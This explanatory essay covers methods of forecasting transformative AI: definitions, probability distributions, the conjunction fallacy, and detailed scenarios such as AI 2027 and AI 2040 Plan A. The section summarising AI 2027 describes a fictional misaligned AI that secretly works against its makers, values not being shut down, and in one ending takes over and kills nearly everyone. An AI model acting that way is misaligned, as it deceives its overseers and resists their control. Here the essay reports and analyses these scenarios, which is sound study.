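# Scenarios and evidence in forecasting transformative AI, and how much confidence the forecasts deserve

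## Transformative AI, the Singularity and two ways of forecasting them

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Governments, AI companies, charitable foundations and researchers want to know when it might arrive and what the years around its arrival would look like. Forecasters approach these questions in two main ways. Some write scenarios, which are connected accounts of how events could unfold. Others use trend data, mathematical models and expert judgement to build probability distributions, which assign a probability to each possible outcome, such as each year in which the technology might arrive.

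### Which event a forecast is about

Holden Karnofsky gave the term its usual meaning in 2016. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a post for the grant-making foundation where he worked, he defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a change "comparable to" the one that followed the invention of farming or the rise of industry, or a greater one. Because that wording leaves so much to judgement, he added a longer definition that lists three developments, any one of which is enough:

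- AI systems can do everything that human scientists do, unaided, in developing some other technology that then drives a transition of this size.
- AI systems can perform, at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 accounted for most of the world's full-time jobs or for over half of its wages.
- A technology that itself consists of AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, becomes the main driver of the transition.

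The short definition describes an effect on the world, while the first two items on the list describe what AI systems can do. Systems can have those abilities years before they have that effect, so two forecasters who both say "transformative AI" may be predicting the dates of different events. Karnofsky accepted that neither definition strictly implies the other.

The size of the change is easy to underestimate. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Luke Muehlhauser reported that most people who encountered the foundation's definition misunderstood it, perhaps because they had heard so much about a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually means something much smaller. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and they changed far more after the industrial revolution than around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution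 or the two world wars.

Other people use the term more loosely. *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI* notes that some mean the kind of change that electricity or the internal combustion engine brought. A scenario-planning project, *Transformative AI and Scenario Planning for AI X-risk*, defines it as AI that causes significant and irreversible changes broad enough to affect all of society. On a generous reading, the AI of 2026 may already meet that definition. Even the strict sense is imprecise. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) points out that it is far from obvious what would make a change "comparable" to the industrial revolution.

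Forecasts also use related terms that name different events. Karnofsky quoted a definition of artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as a machine that could perform any intellectual task a human can. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, require only that AGI match or surpass human intelligence across a range of tasks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as greatly exceeding human performance in virtually every domain of interest. The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts and scenarios, uses a much narrower milestone called Automated Coder. An AI company reaches it when it would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI.

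Any of these can arrive without some of the others. Karnofsky imagined AI that lacks many ordinary human abilities but can read the scientific literature, form hypotheses and design experiments, and so speeds up technology as much as the industrial revolution did. That would be transformative AI without AGI. Automated Coder concerns one kind of work inside one company, and a company could reach it while hospitals, farms and ministries ran much as before. So a forecaster who expects Automated Coder in 2028 does not necessarily disagree with one who expects transformative AI in 2034.

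### Two early attitudes to prediction

The Singularity is a hypothesised point at which machines improve themselves so fast that ordinary prediction fails. The word comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point near which a function grows without limit. The function 1/x has one at zero, since it equals 10 when x is 0.1, 1,000 when x is 0.001, and keeps growing as x gets closer to zero. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled John von Neumann speaking in the 1950s of an approaching "singularity" in human history, beyond which human affairs could not continue as people knew them. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. He called this an "intelligence explosion". Fisher and Severini cite a count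 of nine overlapping versions of the Singularity idea.

*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) centres on the failure of prediction. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer, argued from the steady improvement of computer hardware that greater-than-human intelligence would exist within thirty years. It might come from computers, large networks, close links between people and machines, or biology. Such an intelligence would drive progress faster, and would create still greater intelligence in even less time. Vinge compared the step to the one from animals to humans. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, whereas people can try out possibilities in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. A further step of that size would bring "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

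Vinge thought that the world after the Singularity largely could not be forecast, but he was willing to date the event itself. He wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030, a window that has about four years left. He also described how it might never come. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, the hardware of 1992 could have been as much as ten orders of magnitude (a factor of ten billion) less powerful than a brain, and growth in hardware performance might level off in the early 2000s. He gave no number for his confidence in the 2005 to 2030 window, so "I'll be surprised" could mean a one-in-five chance of being wrong or a one-in-a-hundred chance, and nobody can hold him to either.

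The inventor Ray Kurzweil took nearly the opposite view of what lies beyond the Singularity. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he granted that it is hard to see past the Singularity but held that human powers of abstraction are good enough for meaningful statements about life afterwards. He was even more confident in trends. He estimated that the rate of technical progress doubles every decade and concluded that the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. The figure follows if the ten decades run at 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 1,024 times the rate of 2000, which gives 10 × 2,046, or 20,460 years of progress. This counts each decade at its final rate; using the starting rate instead gives half as much.

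From such trends Kurzweil drew dates. Computers would pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to be indistinguishable from a person in conversation, by the end of the 2020s. Kurzweil, in his questions and answers on *The Singularity Is Near*, put the Singularity itself in 2045. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), by a research group that studies AI forecasts, reconstructs how he reached that year:

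1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 buys hardware that performs about 10¹⁷ computations per second.
2. The world by then spends about $10¹² a year on computing, which is 10⁹ lots of $1,000. One year's new machines therefore perform 10⁹ × 10¹⁷ = 10²⁶ computations per second.
3. All living human brains together also perform about 10²⁶, at roughly 10¹⁶ for each of some ten billion people. New hardware now matches humanity every year.
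4. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 buys 10²⁶ computations per second. One year's machines then perform 10³⁵, a billion times the human total, and Kurzweil calls this the Singularity.

AI Impacts could find no clear reason why the Singularity should come at a billion times human capacity if parity in the early 2030s was not disruptive enough. At the average pace these figures imply, a threshold of a million would bring the date forward by about four years, and a threshold of one by more than a decade. The calculation also leaves out software. Kurzweil agreed that hardware alone is not sufficient and expected exponential progress in brain scanning to supply the rest, but AI Impacts notes that he never put that progress on the same timeline as the hardware. The 2045 date is therefore based on a trend in the price of computing and a guess about how much computing is enough.

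Kurzweil answered doubts that anyone can predict technology by comparing it to a gas. The laws of thermodynamics describe a gas very reliably even though nobody can predict the path of one molecule, and he said that technology likewise follows a smooth overall trend even though the fate of one company or design is unpredictable. The analogy supports extrapolating computing prices better than it supports his predicted date, because a smooth price curve does not show what machines will be able to do at a given price.

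Long-range extrapolation of this sort is older than computers. Fisher and Severini describe how the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal output early in the twentieth century and concluded that the rate of technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. They also distinguish writers who treat the transformation as inevitable, such as Vinge and Kurzweil, from those who treat it as probable. Bostrom belongs to the second group. He argued in 2009 that the transformation depends on present trends continuing and on superintelligence being technically feasible, and that both conditions are likely but not certain.

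### Scenarios and evidence-based forecasts

A scenario describes a course of events, with or without a probability attached. In an invented example, a company's coding AI doubles the speed of its research in 2028, a foreign government steals the system, the two states race to improve it, and they sign a treaty after an accident in 2030. The reader can see who acts, in what order and why, and can look for the point where a different decision would have changed the result. AI 2027, which the AI Futures Project published in 2025, is the best-known recent example.

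An evidence-based forecast derives a probability distribution from data, a model or systematically collected judgements. It might give transformative AI a 31% chance of arriving by the end of 2030. An insurer or a ministry can weigh that probability against the cost of preparing. But the probability does not describe events such as thefts or treaties, so alone it gives readers little idea what to prepare for.

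Both kinds of work draw on uneven material. Avin (2024), in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, surveys the available methods and concludes that none of them reliably predicts the future of AI. Fiction has to entertain, which pulls it towards extremes and towards robots with bodies. Surveys of experts record what people believe but not why, and all the answers could be wrong in the same direction. Trends change when feedback or a sudden discovery intervenes. Workshops in which experts and laypeople work through possible futures together include more perspectives, but they take a lot of time and depend heavily on who is in the room. Avin thinks these methods are mainly valuable for widening the range of futures that people consider and giving them a common language. People who build probability distributions usually want more than that, but even a very wide distribution can be useful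 because it shows how little anyone knows.

Many projects combine the two families. Avin favours role-playing exercises in which participants act out a scenario based on data and expert knowledge. Scenario writers often take their dates from a quantitative model, as the AI Futures Project did. Conversely, forecasters who put a probability on a war or a collapse in investment generally have to imagine how it would come about. The distinction still matters because readers can easily mistake a vivid scenario for an estimate of how likely it is. Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues (2009), in *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism*, complained that the best-known futurists each developed only one story, and that Kurzweil attached no probabilities to his dates.

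### How to read a distribution over arrival years

A credence is the probability a person gives to a claim. Someone whose credence in rain tomorrow is 30% thinks rain less likely than not but would not be astonished by it. A probability distribution assigns such a number to every possible outcome, and the numbers add up to 100%. Suppose that an imaginary forecaster, Maria, writes down these credences about the arrival of transformative AI:

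| Year of arrival | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 4% | 4% |
| 2028 | 8% | 12% |
| 2029 | 10% | 22% |
| 2030 | 9% | 31% |
| 2031 | 8% | 39% |
| 2032 | 7% | 46% |
| 2033 | 6% | 52% |
| 2034–2040 | 20% | 72% |
| 2041–2060 | 14% | 86% |
| After 2060, or never | 14% | 100% |

The mode is the single most likely year for transformative AI to arrive, here 2029. (The row for 2034–2040 shows 20%, but it covers seven years, so each gets only about 3%.) Even so, Maria gives 2029 a probability of just 10%, and the five years from 2028 to 2032 a total of only 42%.

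The median is the year by which the running total reaches half, here 2033. It falls later than the mode because transformative AI cannot arrive before the present but could arrive almost any time after it. A journalist could accurately report either that Maria thinks 2029 is the most likely year or that she gives even odds of arrival by 2033. The difference matters for scenarios because scenario writers often follow the mainline, the course of events they think most likely, with every factor going as expected. Maria could write a mainline scenario in which transformative AI arrives in 2029 and still believe that it will probably arrive later. She cannot calculate a mean year, because she gives some probability to transformative AI never arriving.

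The far end of a distribution is called its tail. Maria's distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that it gives extreme outcomes much more probability than a bell curve would. A bell curve centred on 2033, with about two thirds of its probability within ten years of that date, leaves roughly 0.3% for the years after 2060. Maria leaves 14% for those years and "never" combined. If she replaced her table with the bell curve for convenience, she would treat a real possibility as negligible.

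Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If Maria makes fifty forecasts at 70% and about thirty-five come true, she is well calibrated at that level; if only twenty-five do, she is overconfident. Checking this takes many forecasts, but transformative AI will arrive at most once. If it arrives in 2036, that would neither confirm nor refute the probabilities in her table. Evidence about her calibration has to come from other questions, such as next year's benchmark scores or company revenues, and it is debatable how much skill at those carries over to forecasting transformative AI.

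### Coverage and confidence

Maria's table covers every year, but futures also differ in who builds the technology, how fast it spreads and what governments do about it, and the table has no columns for these. A scenario can include them all, but only along one path. How much of the range of possible futures a method covers is therefore one of the two things that determine the value of these forecasts.

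The other is how forecasters' own fallibility should affect their confidence. In 2016, for example, Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy put the probability of transformative AI within twenty years at 10% or more. He was fairly confident that a maximally thorough investigation would also arrive at 10% or more, and highly confident that it would arrive at 1% or more. He published the estimate even though he expected that further work might change it. A forecaster in that position might lower the figure, spread the probability more widely or leave the estimate unchanged. The right choice depends on whether the doubt concerns evidence still to come or the soundness of the reasoning already done.

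## How a single detailed scenario is written and what its detail costs

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025. The scenario follows a fictional company and successive generations of its AI systems month by month through 2027, with figures for revenue, electricity use and the speed of research. Its authors are Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher; the forecasters Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean; and the blogger Scott Alexander. They compare their task to predicting how a third world war in 2027 would go, and consider it impossible but worth attempting.

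### The story

The story begins in mid-2025 with AI agents, systems that carry out computer tasks on their own, which are impressive in theory and unreliable in practice. The leading American company, OpenBrain, concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research. By early 2026 its systems give it a "progress multiplier" of 1.5, meaning that it improves its algorithms as much in one week as its staff would in a week and a half without AI. In January 2027 a new system, Agent-2, triples the pace. A month later China, which has about 12% of the world's AI computing power, steals Agent-2's weights. (Weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI system, so anyone who copies them has the system.)

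During 2027 the systems go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing people at everything. One of them, Agent-4, is misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from those its makers tried to give it, and it secretly works against them. OpenBrain's researchers notice warning signs, and in October someone leaks their memo to the *New York Times*. A committee of company and government representatives must then decide whether to slow down, with the Chinese project only two months behind.

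The story then splits into two endings. In the race ending, OpenBrain continues, its AI systems design successors that share their own goals, and robots build more robots. A treaty between the United States and China in 2028 appears to end the rivalry, but both countries' AI systems are misaligned and the treaty leaves them jointly in charge. In 2030 the systems kill almost everyone with a bioweapon. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain uses its lead of a few months to switch to a safer way of building AI, and the switch happens to work. A similar treaty follows, but the American systems have the goals their makers intended.

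### How the authors wrote it

In August 2026, Lifland described how the scenario was written in *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an episode of Daniel Filan's AI safety podcast AXRP. By his account, he wrote a first version in early 2024 with some help from Kokotajlo. Larsen joined around the middle of that year, and Dean worked part-time on the forecasts of computing power and security. Alexander rewrote several drafts, including the last, to make them more engaging. The group wrote the scenario one period at a time until it reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. It also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants play out a crisis, and collected comments from more than 100 people.

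The evidence for AI 2027 gets weaker as the scenario moves further into the future. For 2025 and 2026, the authors mostly extended existing trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. In 2027, AI's help with AI research begins to speed up progress substantially, and the authors warn that their uncertainty also grows substantially. The scenario takes about a year to go from research assistant to superhuman system. That was roughly their median estimate, but they thought a pace five times faster or slower was plausible, which gives a range of about ten weeks to five years. By autumn 2027, they are guessing at the strategy of systems more capable than the best humans, which they compare to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. Vinge had earlier argued that prediction fails at about this point.

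When Lifland began drafting, 2027 was close to Kokotajlo's median for AI that could do essentially all human work. By publication Kokotajlo's median had moved later, though the team still saw 2027 as one of the most likely years. In November 2025 they added a note to the scenario saying that 2027 had been their mode and that their medians were somewhat later. Lifland told AXRP that moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have required a great deal of rewriting, so they made few changes of that kind. They did copy the forecasts of computing power straight into the story, because Dean had done much of that work early and the numbers were easy to adjust. The timelines model that accompanies the scenario came later and mostly explains their reasoning, so it is less closely tied to the date in the title than a reader might assume.

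The authors included some details that they expected to be wrong. Nobody knows what an advanced AI would want, so they listed hypotheses and used the most likely one in the story. In this hypothesis, the AI comes to value things that are useful for almost any purpose, such as knowledge, influence and not being shut down, for their own sake. Lifland loosely recalled that they had given it a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. At 15%, they would expect to be wrong about the AI's motives about six times out of seven. It is much more likely that the AI's goals would simply differ from its makers' goals, but if the authors had written only that, critics would have had little to dispute and the authors would have had little to build the rest of the plot on.

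The authors thought the race ending more likely and wrote it first. They added the slowdown ending to work out what success would look like from the same starting point and which decisions would separate the two outcomes, and because they worried that a single ending would make them look more confident than they were. For a while they tried to write a version in which people have much longer than two or three months to make AI safe, but they could not find a political path to it that seemed realistic. The slowdown ending they published therefore depends on luck, as Lifland acknowledged, and they say in the scenario that they do not recommend it as a plan.

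### Why the likeliest steps add up to an unlikely calm

Lifland gave Filan a reason not to write down the most likely event at every step, even if the author's goal is accuracy. Suppose each month has a 3% chance of a wildly surprising event. In any single month, the better guess is that none occurs, so the author writes 36 quiet months in a row. If the months are independent, the probability of 36 quiet months is 0.97³⁶, or about 33%, so the story would be too calm about two times out of three.

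The quiet version is still the single most likely sequence. One surprise in month 14 and none in any other month, for example, has a probability of only about 1% (0.03 × 0.97³⁵). But there are so many alternatives that together they are more likely than the quiet version. Every mainline has this weakness, because over a long enough period at least one factor will probably not go as expected.

A scenario that includes about as many surprises as its writers expect is easy for critics to attack, because each particular surprise would almost certainly be wrong. Lifland thought that *AI 2027* probably included too few. In an introduction that Manuel, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, reposted there, Kokotajlo wrote that the team was "highly uncertain" and hoped that the story would "rhyme with reality". That is a modest and reasonable aim, but he did not explain how to judge whether the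 story had met it.

### A scenario that recommends

In July 2026 the group published another long scenario. The announcement, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction", though one the authors find plausible enough to aim for. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence until 2040. Without their intervention, it would have arrived there in 2030.

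Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explained the rule behind the plot in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The United States makes only good choices, because the authors have decreed it. Every other country behaves as the authors think it really would, and tries to thwart the United States when it has a reason to. The plot therefore needs an agreement that holds even if each side expects the other to cheat:

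1. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips.
2. They trace the existing chips, and the authors estimate that they could find 98.5% of them.
3. They move the chips to data centres that the other side's inspectors can audit.
4. They raise a shared limit on AI capability in step, and pause in the mid-2030s at systems about as able as the most brilliant people. These systems then work on how to make more powerful AI safe.

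The 1.5% of chips that inspectors miss set the timetable for the rest of the story. According to the scenario's calculations, a secret project using them would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion, so the two governments have roughly that long to finish.

If no such treaty is ever signed, *AI 2040* will not have made a false prediction. It does contain conditional forecasts, for instance that China would accept this offer, but nobody can test them unless an American president makes the offer. The date in the title is a target, chosen partly for the sake of the story, and not the group's forecast for superintelligence. Alexander writes that the AI systems in the story start an intelligence explosion soon after 2040 only "for narrative flow", and that if they judged it safer to wait until 2100, people should let them.

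### The conjunction rule

Each detail that an author adds to a story can lower the probability that the whole story is true, and can never raise it. This follows from the conjunction rule of probability theory:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

The probability that A and B both happen is the probability of A multiplied by P(B given A), the probability of B if A happens. Because P(B given A) cannot exceed 1, A and B together cannot be more probable than A alone. If there is a 30% chance of rain tomorrow and a 50% chance that the bus is late if it rains, the chance of rain and a late bus is 0.3 × 0.5, or 15%.

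A scenario becomes much less likely as steps are added. If ten steps each have an 80% chance of happening, and are independent, meaning that the outcome of one doesn't affect the chances of the others, the probability that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. The table shows how quickly the probability falls for other chains.

| Probability of each step | Ten steps | Twenty steps |
|---|---|---|
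| 80% | 11% | 1% |
| 90% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 60% | 36% |

Maria, the imaginary forecaster from earlier, thinks 2029 is the most likely year for transformative AI to arrive, and gives it a 10% chance. She writes a mainline scenario in which it arrives that year. In her story, a government then takes control of the leading project, which she thinks is 70% likely if AI arrives in 2029, and a foreign state steals the system, which she thinks is 50% likely if both of those things happen. The whole story has a probability of 0.10 × 0.7 × 0.5, or 3.5%, even though it contains only three claims and uses her most likely year. She could reasonably publish it and still offer odds of 25 to 1 against it.

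*AI 2027* acknowledges that concreteness means "depicting one of many possible futures". The danger is that extra detail often makes a story feel more likely to readers.

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested professional forecasters for this error and published the results in 1983. Their subjects were 115 participants in a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, most of them analysts from industry, universities or research institutes. Some estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations at some time in 1983. Others estimated the probability that Russia would invade Poland and that the two superpowers would suspend relations. The second probability can't be higher than the first, because the suspension occurs whenever both events do. But the average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and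 0.47% for both events, using geometric means to keep a few very high answers from dominating.

The congress participants made the same mistake about oil, though by a smaller margin. They estimated the probability of a 30% fall in American oil consumption at 0.22%, and the probability of such a fall together with a dramatic price rise at 0.36%. Students at the University of British Columbia estimated the probability of a North American flood that drowned more than 1,000 people at 2.2%, and the probability of a Californian earthquake that caused such a flood at 3.1%.

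Tversky and Kahneman thought that a plausible cause misleads people because they find it easier to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely both are. If an invasion of Poland has a 1% chance, and a break in diplomatic relations has a 30% chance given an invasion, the chance of both is 0.3%. But the 30% comes to mind first, and people who adjust down from it may stop too soon. Scenarios consist largely of causes followed by effects, so they encourage this error in almost every paragraph.

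The Poland result has a more charitable interpretation. Each participant saw only one version of the question, so nobody contradicted themselves. Those who read about Poland may have learned that an invasion was a real possibility and could cause a break. Their higher number could then be the better one, and the other group's number too low because they had not thought of an invasion. The two averages still cannot both be right, but on this interpretation a scenario can correct a forecast as well as distort it. A reader who learns of an overlooked route to some outcome should raise their probability for the outcome, and it should end up at least as high as their probability for the route.

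*Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, by Collins, examines a broader objection from the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, who argued that the conjunction fallacy and several other biases disappear when people answer in frequencies ("how many out of 100?") instead of probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman's own data support part of this. When they asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% gave the second group the higher figure. When they asked how many of 100 men fell into each group, 25% did. When the students first estimated how many of the men were over 55, the rate fell to 11%.

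Counting cases greatly reduces the error but doesn't eliminate it, and it takes little effort. A reader of *AI 2027* could imagine 1,000 ways the next few years might go, estimate how many involve AI escaping human control, and then estimate how many of those begin with China stealing an American system. The counts would still be guesses, because the 1,000 futures are imaginary, unlike the men in the survey. But this method makes it hard to give the narrower scenario a higher count than the broader one that contains it.

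### What imagining scenarios did to experts

Philip Tetlock, a political scientist known for checking experts' predictions against what happened, found a related problem when people imagine several futures in turn. Consultants sell scenario exercises to businesses as a cure for overconfidence. Clients imagine a wider range of futures than usual and work out what could bring about each one. Tetlock tried this with his political experts, according to Econlib (2006), an economics site. He asked them to imagine scenarios for the break-up of Canada and for the Japanese economy, and compared the probabilities they gave before and after.

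Before the exercise, the experts' probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to about 100%, as they should when exactly one outcome will happen. Afterwards the experts thought every outcome was more likely, and for Canada the average expert's probabilities added up to 158%. The exercise also raised their probabilities for events that did not happen, so it made the forecasts less accurate as well as less coherent.

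For example, an expert thinking about Canada's future might picture Quebec seceding, then the Maritime provinces staying close to Ontario, then Alberta considering closer ties with the United States. Each picture is vivid and each step follows from the last, so it takes effort to keep the duller possibilities in mind.

Rescaling the numbers to add up to 100% would not remove the distortion. Suppose that an expert starts with 70% for a united Canada, 20% for the secession of Quebec alone and 10% for a wider break-up. After imagining the two kinds of break-up, the expert still gives a united Canada 70% but raises the others to 50% and 38%, for a total of 158%. Dividing each by 1.58 gives 44%, 32% and 24%. The probability of a united Canada has fallen from 70% to 44%, even though the expert has learned nothing new about the country.

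Tetlock divided experts into foxes, who are open-minded and draw on many ideas, and hedgehogs, who fit events to one big theory. Foxes were generally the better forecasters, but those who specialised in the topic at hand inflated their probabilities more than anyone else. Hedgehogs avoided this error because they dismissed the odd hypotheticals. Many readers of AI scenarios are knowledgeable people who pride themselves on considering unusual possibilities, so they may be especially prone to the same inflation.

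According to *AI 2027*, one benefit of writing out a whole scenario is that it can make the writers realise that a possibility is more or less likely than they had thought. Tetlock's results give a reason to distrust some of those realisations. One test is whether the writer can name a fact or an obstacle that the exercise brought to light. If the future has only become easier to imagine, the writer should return to the earlier probability.

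In a later forecasting tournament, Tetlock and his colleagues still trained some participants to imagine new futures and consider more possibilities. The same training warned them against overpredicting change and against giving mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100%.

### When multiplication misleads

The conjunction rule is a theorem, but it does not support an argument that critics often base on it. They list the steps in a scenario, give each a middling probability, multiply the probabilities, and conclude that the outcome is very unlikely. This argument, sometimes called the multiple-stage fallacy, can fail in several ways.

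The steps may depend on each other. Suppose there is a 75% chance that AI progress is fast, in which case each of ten steps has a 95% chance of happening, and a 25% chance that progress is slow, in which case each has a 35% chance. The overall probability of each step is 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.35, or 80%. The probability that all ten happen is 0.75 × 0.95¹⁰ + 0.25 × 0.35¹⁰, or about 45%. A critic who treats the steps as independent gets 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. That is too low because each step that happens is evidence that progress is fast, which makes the next step more likely. The second step has a probability of 88% once the first has happened, and the third has a probability of 92% once the first two have.

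Some events in *AI 2027* make later ones more likely. China steals Agent-2 because AI has become so good at research, and the theft intensifies the race. The leaked memo has the opposite effect, because it increases the pressure to slow down and so makes the scenario's "race" ending less likely. A forecaster has to estimate the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones have happened, and this can lower the product of the probabilities as well as raise it.

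An outcome can also come about in many ways. The conclusion of *AI 2027* doesn't depend on most of its plot. Lifland thinks the end of the race branch is overdetermined, because people lose by one mechanism or another once everyone has handed power to misaligned AI, and the bioweapon is only the one the scenario uses. If the published route has an 11% chance, four other routes have 8% each, and at most one of the five can happen, the outcome has a 43% chance. Showing that the bioweapon is improbable is therefore only weak evidence against the 43% figure.

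The same reasoning applies to good outcomes, which can also come about in many ways, and it counts most against plans. Tversky and Kahneman warned that scenarios make people overrate outcomes that need a series of likely steps, such as the success of a careful plan, compared with outcomes that can happen in many individually unlikely ways, such as the plan's failure. *AI 2040* recommends a careful plan, so it doesn't have to predict that the plan will happen. But each step that has to go right still lowers the chance that the plan would work if governments tried it.

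Finally, small underestimates compound when a forecaster multiplies the probabilities of successive steps. Suppose the right probability for each of ten steps, given the earlier ones, is 95%, but a forecaster who wants to seem modest writes 80%. Each estimate looks only slightly too low, but the product is 11% when it should be 60%. The forecaster also chooses how many steps to count. Someone who splits an 80% step into two should give each half about 89%. Without this adjustment, adding detail can make any outcome look arbitrarily improbable.

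A forecaster can detect this error by making the same kind of argument for the opposite outcome. Suppose a sceptic lists ten things that must happen for people to lose control of advanced AI, gives each an 80% chance, and multiplies them to get 11%. A pessimist lists ten things that must go right for people to keep control and gets 11% the same way. The two results add up to about 21%, but they should add up to 100%, because people either keep control or lose it. Tetlock's experts made the opposite mistake when their probabilities added up to 158%.

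Each uncertain detail added to a scenario makes the whole less likely, so the exact story of *AI 2027* will almost certainly not happen, as its authors say themselves. This does not show that superhuman AI or loss of control is unlikely, because those outcomes do not depend on every detail of the story. The scenario offers a causal argument for them, and a critic has to identify a weak step in it and say what would probably happen instead.

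### What the detail is good for

Writing out a sequence of events can expose contradictions that a forecaster could miss when entering "20% chance of a treaty by 2030" in a table. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* gives an example from the group's own work. The group was drafting a scenario in which the United States and China would agree to a pause before either had AI that could code better than people. While working out the details, the writers realised that a robust agreement would be much harder without technology to check compliance, and that much of this technology did not exist. They added an earlier crash programme to develop it, and they also changed their real policy priorities.

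The failed attempts to write a better slowdown ending for *AI 2027* were similarly informative. The writers had assumed that more time would help, but found that they could not describe how the world would get it. This is weaker evidence than a missing technology, since the difficulty may come from the writers' limited knowledge of politics rather than a real obstacle, but it did point them to a specific problem.

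A story also helps people find where they disagree. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of *AI 2040* objected that the scenario never considers the American government taking over the AI companies, which the commenter thought politically tempting and legally possible. Two people who differ only over whether transformative AI has a 20% or a 40% chance by 2030 might argue for a long time before finding such a specific point. *AI 2027* invited such objections and announced plans to award thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios.

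Lifland also wanted to reach a wide audience. He told AXRP that a scenario feels more real and pressing than an abstract argument and that people are more likely to read it to the end. He thought Alexander's rewriting probably contributed a great deal to the scenario's success. But the vividness that keeps people reading also leads them to overestimate how likely the story is.

Lastly, anyone can see when a detailed claim turns out to be wrong, while readers can't check a table of arrival years until the year in question has passed. In *AI 2027*'s scenario for 2026, OpenBrain has annual revenue of $35 billion, AI uses 2.5% of American power capacity, and the stock market rises by 30%. Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021), also made claims that people could later grade.

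Counting hits and misses is a poor way to judge a scenario whose authors were much more confident in some claims than in others. If a claim they thought 90% likely turns out wrong, that should count heavily against them, unlike a wrong detail they gave a 15% chance, which they expected to miss. Readers can tell the difference only if the authors published their probabilities in advance.

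## How sets of contrasting scenarios cover the possible futures

A single scenario describes one possible future, so planners who want to prepare for several write a scenario set, which is a group of contrasting scenarios that together represent a range of futures. They then test a decision against each scenario.

### How planners build a set

Scenario planning became a business method at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell. In the early 1970s, Pierre Wack and his fellow planners wrote scenarios that prepared managers for a sharp rise in the oil price, shortly before the crisis of 1973. Wack later wrote that their first attempt had been of little use because it combined the obvious uncertainties, and managers learned only that the future was uncertain. The planners did better once they separated what was already bound to happen from what was still open.

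Suppose that a health authority wants to plan for diagnostic AI in 2035. It could proceed as follows:

1. It lists the factors that will shape the outcome: the ageing of the population, the accuracy of the AI, its price, and whether the law lets it work without a doctor.
2. It picks out the factors that are both important and uncertain. Ageing is important but fairly predictable, so it goes into every scenario unchanged. The other three remain.
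3. It gives each remaining factor a few possible values and combines them. With two values each, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations.
4. It discards combinations that do not hold together. A legislature is unlikely to let inaccurate AI work unsupervised, which rules out two of the eight, one for each price.
5. From the six that are left, it chooses a few that would call for different decisions, and writes each up as a story.

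Many planners shorten the third step by keeping only two factors, which gives four scenarios. Morphological analysis, which the astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed in the 1940s, keeps more factors and lists every combination before anyone chooses among them. Six factors with three values each make 3⁶, or 729, combinations. Analysts can check the values in pairs instead of reading all 729. Six factors form 15 pairs, and each pair has nine combinations of values, so there are 135 judgements to make. Each pair of values that the analysts reject rules out 81 of the 729 combinations.

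### The British government's scenarios

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five futures that British ministries can use to test their policies. The office built the first version in 2023 with more than 70 experts. They chose five critical uncertainties and gave each two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. They then checked the outcomes against one another, which reduced the combinations to 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

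The office's 2026 update kept the framework but separated AI's effect on jobs from how widely people use AI, making six uncertainties. It scores each one from 1 to 5. "Distribution" covers how many companies and countries compete at the frontier and how easily others can get access to their systems. "Security" covers whether AI stays under control and how much harm malicious users do with it.

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
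|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

These scores come from the scenario headings. The charts and the list of changes sometimes differ from these by a point, so the scores are only rough labels.

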